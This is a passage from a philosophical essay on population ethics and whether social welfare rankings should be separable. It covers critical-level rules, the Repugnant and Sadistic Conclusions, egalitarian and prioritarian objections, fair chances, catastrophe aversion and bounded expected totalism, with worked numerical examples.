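The delayed birth removes a below-average person from the first period and adds an above-average person to the second. Both averages rise, so the rule ranks B higher even though B is worse for everyone. Neither total nor average utilitarianism does this. The example assumes, as Grill does, that the same person could have been born at a different time. If that is impossible, the rule still ranks B higher when B replaces one person with someone worse off and harms the other two.

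Tarsney and colleagues add an objection from physics. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order of very distant events. They would therefore disagree about who belongs to which generation, and the rule could give them different rankings.

Grouping people by their relationships instead of their birth dates doesn't obviously work either. I may have a morally significant relationship with my neighbour, and she may have one with someone else, even if I have none with that third person. Such relationships form chains rather than separate groups, so there are no group averages to add up. The objection is strong against any rule that sums group averages, but it doesn't rule out views on which inequality between pairs of people matters directly.

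### What a fixed critical level costs

Separable rules avoid all these reversals, but every choice of c has an unwelcome consequence. If c is zero, then for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living (just above zero) would be better. For example, ten people at 10 have a total of 100, while 101 people at 1 have a total of 101. Parfit named this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. Curving g doesn't help, because each additional life still adds the same positive amount.

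If c is positive, adding lives between zero and c makes an outcome worse, even though those lives are good for the people who live them. With c = 5 and a linear g, adding two people at 1 lowers the value of the outcome by 8 points, while adding one person at −1 lowers it by only 6. This is an instance of what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the *Sadistic Conclusion*, that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones. Averaging has this consequence only for some populations of other people, but a positive critical level has it whoever else exists, even if nobody else ever lives.

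Raising or lowering c only changes which problem is worse. Sakamoto (2022) points out in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* that a small positive c brings back a weaker version of the Repugnant Conclusion, with lives just above c in place of lives just above zero. A large c has the opposite problem. If c is 30, one person with welfare 30 is better than a billion people with welfare 29.

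Blackorby and colleagues prove that no complete ranking avoids both conclusions if it satisfies utility independence and their basic conditions and has no negative critical levels. Since utility independence is weaker than existence independence, letting c vary with the number of people doesn't help. They choose a positive c and accept the Sadistic Conclusion, for two main reasons. First, their rule ranks a population of good lives above an equally large population of bad ones. The good lives can rank lower only when there are more of them, and adding people with welfare below c is already undesirable under the rule. Second, if any available outcome has average welfare above c, the best one does too, so the troubling comparisons won't affect the choice.

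The second reason works for comparisons between whole populations, but not for additions. Suppose c = 5 and we must add either one person at −1 or two people at 1 to the ten people at 10. The resulting averages, 9 and 8.5, are both well above 5, yet the rule still ranks adding the bad life higher, by 44 to 42. With a critical level of zero, at least, a life that is good for the person living it never counts against an outcome. Some population ethicists also think that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion has had too much influence on the field.

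### Avoiding both conclusions without separability

Blackorby and colleagues also construct a rule that violates separability. It uses the critical-level formula when average welfare is above c, average welfare when the average is between zero and c, and total welfare when the average is zero or less. Outcomes in the first range rank above those in the second, which rank above those in the third, so no population of bad lives can rank above a population of good ones. But in the case of the ten people, the rule still selects the bad life, because both averages are above c. It also makes the family's choice depend on Euclid's welfare. With c = 2, the one-child outcome ranks higher if his welfare was 10, and the two-child outcome ranks higher if it was −14.

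Sakamoto's rule avoids the Sadistic Conclusion for additions too. It scores a population by

$$V = F\!\left(\sum_i g(w_i)\right)+\left(\prod_i \max(w_i,0)\right)^{1/n},$$

where F is an increasing function that never exceeds some limit, g is an increasing function that doesn't get steeper, and g(0) = 0. The second term is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, with any negative level replaced by zero.

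The limit on F blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose g(w) = w and F(s) = s/(1 + |s|), which is always below 1. Ten people with welfare 10 score 10.99, while any number of people with welfare 1 score less than 2. The rule also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding a bad life reduces the geometric mean to zero and lowers the sum, while adding good lives raises the sum and can't bring the geometric mean below zero.

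A single life at zero eliminates the second term. If one person at 0 joins ten people at 10, the score falls from 10.99 to 0.99, making the outcome worse than ten people at 1. Sakamoto considers a galactic utopia with trillions of happy people and finds it unacceptable that one such life would ruin it.

The formula also gives unaffected people a lot of influence over the ranking. Suppose one unaffected person has welfare 0 in every available outcome. The geometric mean is then always zero, and the rule ranks outcomes by the sum alone. Ten people at 10 now score 100/101, and 101 people at 1 score 101/102, so the larger population is better and the rule again implies the Repugnant Conclusion. One infant who lived briefly and in great pain, at any time in history, would have this effect. So in the actual world, the rule almost certainly agrees with an additive rule whose critical level is zero.

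This fragility isn't unique to Sakamoto's formula. If a continuous rule avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, adding one person with welfare just above zero must be at least as good as adding a thousand just below it, and adding a thousand just above zero must be at least as good as adding one just below it. As these levels approach zero, continuity implies that adding one person at zero is exactly as good as adding a thousand, or any other number.

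Suppose that large enough gains to everyone else could make up for adding one person at zero welfare. The same gains would then make up for adding any number of people at zero. If sharing welfare equally never makes things worse, we could spread the total over all of them. The result would be an enormous population with tiny positive welfare, at least as good as the excellent population we started with. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the rule must imply that for some populations of good lives, no gains to the others could make up for adding one life at zero.

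Sakamoto also generalises the complaint behind the Sadistic Conclusion. If one population is at least as good as another, adding it to any background population should be at least as good as adding the other, and strictly better if the first population is strictly better. This condition is equivalent to separability. So anyone who objects to adding the bad life because adding two good lives is better has a reason to accept separability, and therefore at least the weaker version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

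### Reaching additive rules through risk

Several recent theorems derive separability from principles about risk instead of assuming it. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, begin with a choice between two prospects that affects only Bob. Whatever we choose, Ann has welfare 1 if a fair coin lands heads and never exists if it lands tails. The first prospect gives Bob 1 on heads and 7 on tails, and the second gives him 9 on heads and 1 on tails. Bob is certain to exist, and the second prospect is clearly better for him, since it offers an even chance of 9 or 1 instead of 7 or 1. But the expected average welfare is 4 under the first prospect and 3 under the second. Averaging favours the first because Bob gets his 7 when Ann doesn't exist, so her lower welfare doesn't bring down the average.

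Their theorem turns this into two principles. Under the first, a prospect is better if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some state. Roughly, under the second, a prospect is better if it gives better chances to the people who are certain to exist and leaves everyone whose existence is uncertain unaffected. The second principle never compares existing with not existing, and it applies only if a single reordering of the states shows the improvement for everyone certain to exist. Together with anonymity, continuity, completeness for outcomes that are certain and a weak assumption about critical levels, the two principles yield critical-level generalised utilitarianism, with prospects ranked by its expected value.

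Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, give a short argument that shows why risk leads to separability. Their principle of *Personal Good* makes two prospects equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing in both, and the same chances of each welfare level if they exist. Let X and Y be any two populations, and let Z share no members with either. One prospect produces X + Z on heads and Y on tails. The other produces X on heads and Y + Z on tails. Everyone's chances are the same in both, so the prospects are equally good. If we rank prospects by the expected value of some function v, it follows that

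$$v(X+Z)+v(Y)=v(X)+v(Y+Z),$$

and therefore

$$v(X+Z)-v(Y+Z)=v(X)-v(Y).$$

Adding Z leaves the difference between X and Y unchanged, so it can't affect which is better.

Spears and Zuber (2022), in *Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population*, use another principle, that it is better to give the higher welfare level to the possible person who is more likely to exist. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ann will exist along with nine people at welfare 0, and a 40% chance that Bob will exist alone. One of them will have welfare 10 if they exist, and the other 5. Under the principle, it is better to give Ann the 10. Maximising expected average welfare would instead give it to Bob, since the expected average is 4.3 if he gets it and 2.6 if Ann does. Given some basic axioms, Spears and Zuber prove that their principle is equivalent to maximising the expected value of a critical-level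 generalised utilitarian sum.

These results strengthen the case for separability because they don't depend on intuitions about ancient Egypt, but they won't convince everyone who rejects separability. Lederman and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of outcomes may be more fundamental than the ranking of prospects, in which case a defender of averaging could treat the coin toss as evidence against Personal Good. That defender would then have to say that Bob should get the prospect that is worse for him, even though nobody else gains.

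### When some populations are incomparable

All the additive rules so far assume that, for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. Lederman and colleagues relax this assumption for populations of different sizes. On their *critical-set* view, one population is at least as good as another if its score is at least as high for every critical level in a given set. If different levels in the set favour different populations, the two are incomparable.

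Suppose the critical levels range from 0 to 5 and g is a straight line. Ten people at 10 and 101 people at 1 are then incomparable, because the larger population is better at c = 0 and worse at c = 5. Adding one person at −1 and adding two at 1 are also incomparable, because their ranking also reverses between those levels. The view therefore never ranks a population with lives barely above zero above an excellent one merely because it is large enough, and it never ranks adding bad lives above adding good ones. It remains separable because the background cancels out at every critical level. However, it doesn't rule out choosing to add the bad life, and enough lives just above 5 are still better than any given population.

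A wider set of critical levels makes more outcomes incomparable. If it runs from 0 to 50, eleven people at 20 are incomparable with seven at 10, although the first group is both larger and better off. It also matters whether the set includes its endpoints. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) distinguish the band of critical levels that defines such a rule from the set of welfare levels at which adding a person creates incomparability. They show that two common versions of the view, critical-band and critical-range utilitarianism, are equivalent only if the same open interval defines both. For example, if the band includes 0 and 5, adding someone at exactly 0 still makes the outcome worse, and adding someone at exactly 5 still makes it better.

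Lederman and colleagues also argue against incomparability itself. Their principle of *Negative Dominance* holds that one prospect can't be better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any possible outcome of the other. Suppose the critical levels run from 0 to 10, and a coin is tossed. Under the first prospect, if the coin lands heads, Ann exists at welfare level 5 and Bob and Cleo each exist at 5.1; if it lands tails, only Ann exists, at 5. Under the second, Ann and Bob exist at 5 on heads, and Ann and Cleo exist at 5 on tails. Each person has the same chance of existing under both prospects, and Bob and Cleo would be slightly better off under the first, so Personal Good makes the first prospect better. But at these welfare levels, populations of one and three are both incomparable with a population of two, so Negative Dominance implies that the first prospect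 isn't better. They generalise this example to prove that their axioms allow only one critical level.

Those who accept incomparability can reasonably reply that both prospects have an expected population of two, so the disputed critical level doesn't affect how the prospects compare, although it does affect how any two of their outcomes compare. This explains how the first prospect can be better even though none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the second. It also gives those who accept incomparability a reason to reject Negative Dominance and keep both separability and a range of critical levels.

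## Equality, fair chances and shared disasters: reasons to reject separability

Anyone who dislikes the conclusions of these theorems can reject separability, and the most familiar reason to reject it is equality. *Telic egalitarians* think inequality is bad in itself when the people who have less neither chose this nor are to blame for it. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, stresses that equality is a relation between people. If Ann's welfare is 10, she may be the best-off person in her world or the worst-off, but a value that depends only on her welfare is the same in both cases.

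The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) recounts a case that Temkin uses against separability. Space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. In one version, the inhabitants are much better off than people on all other planets, and in another they are much worse off. Their own welfare and the size of the benefit are the same in both versions. Temkin thinks the travellers should make a larger sacrifice to divert the asteroid in the second version. No separable rule can support this judgment, because the choice doesn't affect the other planets. The case involves no uncertainty and the choice doesn't affect who exists, so if Temkin is right, even same-number independence is false.

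Prioritarians reply that the benefit matters equally in both versions, but that in the first we may regret that the asteroid can't go to a planet where people are worse off. They can also explain much of the appeal of equality without comparing people. In a lecture on equality and priority, Parfit discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a choice between moving to a city, where a sick child can get treatment, and moving to a suburb, where a healthy child would gain more. Parfit sets the healthy child's welfare at 20 and the sick child's at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. We can favour the city because benefits matter more at lower levels of welfare, just as climbers find it harder to breathe at high altitudes whether or not anyone is below them. With these numbers, the priority for the worse off has to be strong to favour the city. Sums of square roots and of logarithms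 of welfare both favour the suburb, and a sum of −1/w, where w is welfare, only just favours the city.

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, also compares a world where fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony with one where a billion people each suffer one minute of it. The second world contains more agony in total, about 1,900 years against 1,500, yet the first seems clearly worse. Egalitarians can't explain this by inequality, because neither world contains any.

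Disvaluing inequality doesn't always make a ranking inseparable, either. The Encyclopedia reports a theorem which implies that every prioritarian ranking can be written as total welfare minus some measure of inequality. Suppose we rank outcomes by the sum of square roots. Ann at 1 and Bob at 9 are then exactly as good as both at 4, so we can say that inequality lowers the value of their outcome from 10 to 8. Subtracting this loss from the total gives the same ranking as the square roots, which is separable. If we instead subtract a quarter of the gap between every pair of people, we get the rank-weighted rule from the three-user example with all its scores halved, which is not separable. So the relational nature of inequality refutes separability only if we add a judgement like Temkin's about the asteroid.

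Attitude surveys don't supply that judgement. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), 87% of participants were averse to inequality in society and 79% to risk in their own lives. Prioritarianism fits these answers as well as egalitarianism does. For 73%, the aversion to inequality was stronger than the aversion to risk. This is evidence against the idea that people judge a society as they would judge a gamble on being anyone in it.

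### Levelling down

If half the population is blind, blinding everyone else would remove an inequality. Parfit's *levelling-down objection* is that telic egalitarians must therefore say this would make the outcome better in one way, though it would benefit nobody. Most egalitarians answer that the outcome would still be much worse overall. Parfit replies that a moral theory can rank outcomes correctly and still be wrong about which facts make them better.

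Temkin traces the objection to a principle he calls the Slogan, which says that one situation can be in some way worse (or better) than another only if it is in some way worse (or better) for someone. He thinks we should reject it. Suppose a generation can either have children now and use up its resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. Different children would be born in each case, so depletion is worse for no one who ever lives, but it is still the worse policy. Many people would also find it bad if mass murderers fared better than saints in the afterlife, even if this harmed nobody. Temkin adds Ingmar Persson's argument that prioritarians themselves depart from the spirit of the Slogan, since they hold that a benefit improves the outcome more if it goes to someone worse off, even though that person gains no more from it.

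Parfit answers that his objection doesn't depend on the Slogan. We can accept that deserved punishment makes an outcome better without benefiting anyone, and still find it incredible that universal blindness would be better in any way. He calls the objection forceful but not decisive, which seems fair. Temkin accepts the implication: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." Other egalitarians, following Shelly Kagan and Frances Kamm, could say that equality has value only in some circumstances and that universal blindness isn't one of them.

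The levelling-down objection is a poor argument for separability. A rank-weighted rule with positive weights satisfies strong Pareto, so it never ranks the levelled-down outcome higher. Someone can also adopt such a rule without valuing equality. The philosopher Lara Buchak asks how a person would evaluate a society if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it, and argues that they should give extra weight to the worse possibilities. Her argument leads to a rank-weighted rule in which nobody's loss counts as an improvement in any respect.

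### Inequality among people who deal with one another

Before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, people in Europe and America may have been unequally well off. Telic egalitarians must count this as bad, but many people find it hard to see why. On the local view, discussed with the Egyptian case, inequality is bad only among people with certain relationships, such as trading partners or fellow citizens. Tarsney and colleagues, who take this view seriously, give the example of a person whose life would be slightly good but much worse than those of others in the community. On this view, perhaps nobody ought to create that person. The conflict with separability arises even when outcomes are certain.

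Because such relationships form chains rather than separate groups, a local rule can compare people in pairs:

$$V=\sum_i w_i-k\sum_{i\sim j}|w_i-w_j|,$$

where the second sum covers each pair of people with a morally significant relationship and k is the weight of inequality. If Ann trades with Bob and Bob with Cleo, but Ann and Cleo have no dealings, Bob's welfare affects how much a gain for Ann counts, but Cleo's doesn't. A chain of relationships may lead from Ann to ancient Egypt, but the influence never travels more than one link.

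The formula also has a weakness, which is that a trade can make the outcome worse even if it benefits both parties and harms nobody. Suppose Ann has 10, Bob has 20 and they have never met, so V is 30. They then begin to trade, and each gains a point. With k at one quarter, V falls to 32 − 2.5 = 29.5, because trading makes their inequality count. We could restrict the penalty to relationships that people don't choose, such as shared citizenship, but then a merger of two countries could benefit everyone and still make the outcome worse. A defender might say that domination or exploitation matters, rather than the gap in welfare. That is more plausible, but an aggregation rule that uses only welfare levels can't express it.

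### Tossing a coin for a benefit

John Harsanyi derived sums of welfare from principles about choice under risk. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that the principles give no weight to fair chances. In one of Parfit's medical cases, for example, Jack and Jill will both die at 40 unless treated, and we can cure only one of them, who will then live to 80. If we measure welfare by years of life, the total is 120 whether we simply cure Jack or toss a coin to decide whom to cure, but the toss seems fairer.

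Some people reply that only what actually happens matters, and that losing the toss is as bad for Jill as never having had a chance. Parfit points out that a patient has good reason to prefer a treatment with a 99% chance of success to one with a 1% chance, even if the patient then dies. Jill has the same kind of reason to prefer the toss.

Whichever way the coin lands, one person lives to 80 and the other to 40, and by anonymity that is as good as curing Jack directly. So every anonymous rule that ranks prospects by the expected value of their outcomes, including non-separable rules such as average utilitarianism and the rank-weighted rules, treats the toss and the direct cure as equally good. The case is therefore not an objection to separability for outcomes that are certain.

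Diamond's case doesn't require us to give up separability for prospects either. *Ex ante prioritarianism* applies a priority function to each person's expected welfare and adds up the results. If the function is the square root, curing Jack scores √80 + √40 = 15.27, while the toss gives both people an expectation of 60 and scores 15.49. A stranger whose prospects are the same either way adds the same amount to both scores. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach for social groups, such as people whose parents had similar incomes. Under one of its axioms, the ranking of two options doesn't depend on any group whose income distribution is the same in both, and the resulting rule still penalises unequal opportunity.

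Separability for prospects fails if the fairness of Jill's chance depends on how it compares with other people's chances. Parfit avoids this by appealing to her low life expectancy if we simply cure Jack, rather than to the gap between her life expectancy and his. Egalitarians and prioritarians therefore have the same dispute about chances as they have about welfare.

The philosopher and economist John Broome defends expected sums by counting unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. If being passed over without a chance is as bad for Jill as losing one year, curing Jack directly gives 80 + 39 = 119 and the toss still gives 120. Temkin rejects Broome's general view that injustice is always bad for someone. He imagines an afterlife containing only sinners, who all fare better than even saints would deserve. This afterlife seems unjust, but the sinners are hardly victims of the injustice.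 Broome answers that retributive justice concerns only how people fare relative to others, so this afterlife contains no injustice.

Broome's reply to Diamond is stronger, because Jill is a clear victim. But egalitarians could argue in the same way that inequality harms the worse off. The asteroid case would then no longer threaten separability, since the welfare of the people on the receiving planet would differ between the two versions. To stop separability from becoming empty, we need an account of welfare that doesn't depend on the ranking we want. Parfit seems right to deny that Europeans were worse off whenever, unknown to them, people in America prospered. It is more plausible that Jill is worse off if someone who owed her a fair chance denied her one.

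### Priority before and after the risk resolves

*Ex post prioritarianism* applies the priority function to people's final welfare in each possible outcome, and then takes the expected value. Suppose we can either toss a coin that will leave Carlie with 80 and Dave with 20, or the reverse, or give both of them 49 for sure. If the priority function is the square root, the ex post rule ranks the sure option higher, by 14 to 13.42, though it lowers each person's expected welfare from 50 to 49. This ranking violates *ex ante Pareto*, the principle that a prospect better for some people and worse for none is better overall. The ex ante rule ranks the toss higher, by 14.14 to 14, though both of its possible outcomes are worse by prioritarian standards than both people having 49.

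Parfit sides with the ex post rule in cases like this. The toss gives both people better expectations, but we know that it will leave someone at 20, and it doesn't seem to matter much that we don't know who. In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson (2022) identifies a further problem for the ex ante rule, which arises in sequences of choices. Suppose we first choose between the toss and giving both people 49.5. The ex ante rule favours the toss. Once the coin has landed, the same rule favours switching to 49 each if that is still possible. Both people then end up with 49 when they could have had 49.5. A planner who foresees the switch can avoid this, but only by rejecting the toss, which the rule initially favours.

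The ex post rule can look wrong even if only one person is affected. In a case from Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and needs treatment before anyone knows which. One treatment would leave her with a welfare level of 4 if the impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. The other would leave her at 2 if it is severe and 10 if it is slight. The second gives her higher expected welfare, 6 against 5.5, but the ex post rule favours the first if it values welfare by its square root. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that this treats a gamble within one life like a conflict between two people. Parfit thinks we should be cautious when deciding for someone whose preferences we don't know, and otherwise respect their choice.

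A third rule avoids the objection when there is only one person to consider, but it violates separability for prospects. It replaces each possible outcome with the *equally distributed equivalent*, the single welfare level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and takes the expected value of these levels. Suppose we find this level by averaging the square roots of people's welfare and squaring the result. Ann can have either 36 for sure or an even chance of 0 or 100, while Cleo's welfare is fixed. If Cleo has 25, the gamble is better, by 31.25 to 30.25. If Cleo has 100, the sure option is better, by 64 to 62.5. The rule is still separable for certain outcomes with the same number of people, because it ranks them by the sum of the square roots of welfare.

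The Encyclopedia compares the rules as follows, assuming that a prospect is better for a person exactly when it gives them higher expected welfare.

| Rule for prospects | Favours a prospect whose outcome is better in every state | Satisfies ex ante Pareto | Ignores people who are sure to be unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ex post prioritarianism | Yes | No | Yes |
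| Ex ante prioritarianism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | Yes | No | No |

Separability therefore doesn't settle the dispute between the two main prioritarian rules. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) derives the ex post rule from a separability condition for prospects, which lets us ignore anyone who faces the same risk in both prospects being compared. The derivation also assumes continuity, the ranking of prospects by expected social value, and two principles for outcomes without risk: strong Pareto and a preference for transfers from the better off to the worse off.

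### Risks that strike everyone at once

Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. If the risks are independent, there is about a 37% chance that nobody dies, about a 37% chance that exactly one person dies, and a negligible chance that everyone dies. If the risk comes from a single event that would kill everyone, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies and a 0.1% chance that everyone does. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. People who think the shared risk is worse are *catastrophe averse*.

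Catastrophe aversion conflicts with separability for prospects, though it is compatible with separability for outcomes without risk, since fewer deaths can always be better. Suppose Ann will die either if a fair coin lands heads or if it lands tails, and we can choose which. If nobody else exists, the two prospects are equally good. Now add 999 strangers who will die if the coin lands heads, whatever we choose. Someone who is catastrophe averse will prefer that Ann die on tails, so adding the strangers changes the ranking. Ex ante Pareto, if extended to ties, also counts against this preference, because each person's risk is the same under both prospects.

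Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that catastrophe aversion also conflicts with sharing risks equally. If two people have independent risks of death p and q, both die with probability pq and both survive with probability 1 − p − q + pq. Making the risks more equal while keeping their sum fixed raises pq, so both outcomes become more likely. For example, if one person is certain to die and the other is safe, there will be exactly one death. If each has an independent risk of one half, there is a quarter chance of no deaths and a quarter chance of two. Anyone who prefers the equal risks on the basis of the number of deaths must think that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one, whereas catastrophe aversion implies that they are more than twice as bad.

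Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked people to compare the certain loss of one unidentified life with independent risks spread over a population, and most of the answers showed catastrophe aversion. But the number of deaths can't capture every concern about equity. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (Fishburn, 1984) sets out six equity conditions for just two people and works out which are compatible. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes fairness in how risks are distributed from fairness in who actually dies, and includes both in one model along with the number of deaths.

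The conflict depends partly on the risks being independent. A lottery that selects exactly one victim gives everyone an equal risk without any chance of a larger disaster. In practice, people may not know how the risks are connected. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider three buildings in an earthquake zone. Fully protecting two of them means exactly one will collapse. Spreading the same resources equally gives each building a one-third risk, but without further information, the possibilities range from exactly one collapse to a one-third chance that all three collapse. They prove that, in Keeney's model, making protection more equal is equivalent to increasing this kind of uncertainty about total losses.

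Egalitarians can prefer a risk of shared disaster to independent risks, because if everyone lives or everyone dies, nobody is worse off than anyone else. The expected equally distributed equivalent can rank the options this way too. Suppose two people each have an even chance of 0 or 100. Calculated with square roots, the score is 50 if they share the same fate and 37.5 if their risks are independent. So concern for equality and aversion to shared disasters, two of the main reasons for rejecting separability, can support opposite choices.

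Defenders of additive rules can accept much of the case against catastrophes. A disaster that kills a whole town may also destroy its institutions and prevent future people from existing, and an additive rule counts these effects. A tiny global risk can also look less negligible when we count expected deaths instead of each person's risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) discusses a proposed limit of 2 in 100 million on the chance that a physics experiment would destroy the world. For one person, that is about the yearly risk of being killed by a shark, but for six billion people it amounts to 120 expected deaths. The paper argues that this risk is at least as unacceptable as the certain loss of 120 lives, which is consistent with expected sums, and that it is worse if we are averse to global risks, which is not.

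The same issue arises if one AI model advises many people. Suppose a million people consult separate advisers, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of making a fatal mistake. One death is expected, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 9 million. If they all rely on a single model, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has a flaw that would kill every user, one death is still expected, but the chance of a million deaths is one in a million. The error rate per user is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart. Real deployments fall between these extremes, because users ask different questions and some check the answers.

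### Near-duplicate lives

If variety among lives is valuable in itself, a life may add less value to the world when others have already lived almost the same one. Kagan and Kamm give a general reason to take this possibility seriously, which is that the same feature can make a different contribution in different contexts. If so, we can't find the value of an outcome by valuing each life separately and adding up the results.

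Suppose we can create either a person with welfare 10 or a very different person with welfare 8. If nobody has lived a life like the first person's, the first option seems better. But if someone already has, and a near-duplicate counts for half, the first life adds only 5 and the second option is better. The outcomes are certain, so this violates separability directly. The ranking depends on how similar the new life is to the earlier one, which welfare levels don't show, and not merely on how well off the earlier person was.

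The view brings back the Egyptology objection almost literally. If the earlier person lived in ancient Egypt, archaeologists could discover that a child born today adds half as much value as we thought, though the child's life is just as good for the child. Limiting the comparison to contemporaries would make the timing of lives matter instead. Bad lives are a harder problem. If repetition reduces the value of good lives, it might seem to reduce the badness of bad ones too, but a thousandth victim of the same torture surely matters as much as the first. A defender could discount only good lives, but would then need to explain why a near-duplicate's happiness could count for half while that person's suffering counted in full.

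## Bounded functions of total welfare and choices under risk

John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism, but they took it for granted that welfare should be added up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding it up. The best known, in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), starts from choices under risk.

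The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and has three premises. The first is that expected utility ranks each person's prospects. This means that some function assigns each outcome a number, the person's utility, and one prospect is better for the person than another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher. The second is that expected utility also ranks prospects for society as a whole. The third is ex ante Pareto. Together, these premises imply that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and anonymity makes the weights equal.

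A coin toss shows where the sum comes from. Write V(a, b) for the social value of an outcome in which Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, and set V(0, 0) to zero. One prospect gives them a and b on heads and nothing on tails. Another gives Ann her a on heads, when Bob gets nothing, and Bob his b on tails, when Ann gets nothing. Each person has the same chances under both prospects. Harsanyi's original Pareto condition makes prospects equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone, so

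$$V(a,b)=V(a,0)+V(0,b).$$

If Bob's utility is fixed at zero, a utility of 5 for sure is exactly as good for Ann as an even chance of 10 or 0, so V(5, 0) must be half of V(10, 0). The same reasoning applies to other utilities and probabilities, so V(a, 0) is proportional to a. The social value is therefore a constant times Ann's utility plus a constant times Bob's. A person whose prospects are the same under two options adds the same amount to the value of both, so social value is separable for prospects too.

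Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities, which may differ from welfare. To get a sum of welfare, we also need what John Broome calls *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, that a prospect is better for a person exactly when it gives them higher expected welfare. If it is reasonable to be cautious with one's own welfare, utility is a concave function of welfare, and Harsanyi's sum looks like a prioritarian one.

### Putting a limit on the total

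Total welfare has no upper limit if the number of people can keep growing. If we rank prospects by expected total welfare, a tiny chance of enough good lives therefore beats any fixed good that is certain, a view known as fanaticism. One way to avoid this is to keep ranking outcomes by total welfare but rank prospects by the expected value of a *bounded function* of the total, whose values stay within a fixed limit. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) calls this combination Bounded Expected Totalism.

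If the function is increasing, a larger total always gets a larger value, so the ranking of sure outcomes stays the same and remains separable. The ranking of prospects changes. Suppose that n good lives have the value

$$u(n)=\frac{n}{n+100},$$

which is one half at 100 lives and never reaches 1. We can save 10 people for sure or take an even chance of saving 21, and anyone we don't save adds nothing to n. If nobody else exists, saving the 10 scores 10/110 = 0.0909. The gamble scores half of 21/121, or 0.0868, so saving the 10 is better.

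If we add 1,000 good lives elsewhere that the choice doesn't affect, saving 10 scores 1,010/1,110 = 0.90991. The gamble scores the average of 1,021/1,121 and 1,000/1,100, which is 0.90994, so it is now better. The ranking reverses when the number of unaffected lives passes 110.

With 1,000 lives in the background, one more life adds about 1/120 as much value as it would in an empty world. The better option changes because the values don't all shrink in the same proportion. In an empty world, the first 10 lives saved are worth 0.091 and the next 11 only 0.083, so the sure option is better. With the background lives, the first 10 are worth 0.00082 and the next 11 are worth 0.00088. The curve is almost straight in that range, and the gamble is better because it saves 10.5 people on average.

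The Egyptology objection therefore applies again whenever there is any risk. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) object that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty can't have only trivial value just because many good things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

They also describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a horrible past. One option modestly benefits everyone alive if the records are true. Another gives a similar benefit to a few people, but only if the records are false. Suppose total welfare is 10,000 if the records are true and 0 if they are false, and that the options add 100 and 10 respectively. Even if the chance of falsification is only 1 in 500, the second option raises the expected value of u more, by 0.00018 compared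 with 0.00010. The bound makes a remote possibility decide the choice, which it was supposed to prevent, because only in that case is there still much value to add.

Bounded functions can also require extreme caution at ordinary probabilities. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, a coin toss leads to 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second prospect offers 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads, but an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10 billion happy years is already close enough to the upper bound, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years. Intuitions about 10⁸⁰ years are unlikely to be reliable, so I put more weight on the utopia case, where the benefits are modest.

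### Overruling everyone the choice affects

Suppose ten people can each have welfare 10 for sure, or they can take a gamble together. If a fair coin lands heads, all ten get 21, and if it lands tails, all ten get 0. Each person's expected welfare from the gamble is 10.5, so if Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, the gamble is better for each of them. But if we apply u to total welfare, the sure option scores 100/200 = 0.5, while the gamble scores half of 210/310, or about 0.34. The bounded rule therefore ranks the sure option higher, even though it is worse for everyone.

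Part of the reason is that they win or lose together. If each person tossed a separate coin, the gambles would score 0.498, just below the sure option, even though each person's chances would be the same. This is another case of catastrophe aversion, and the curve in the function produces it.

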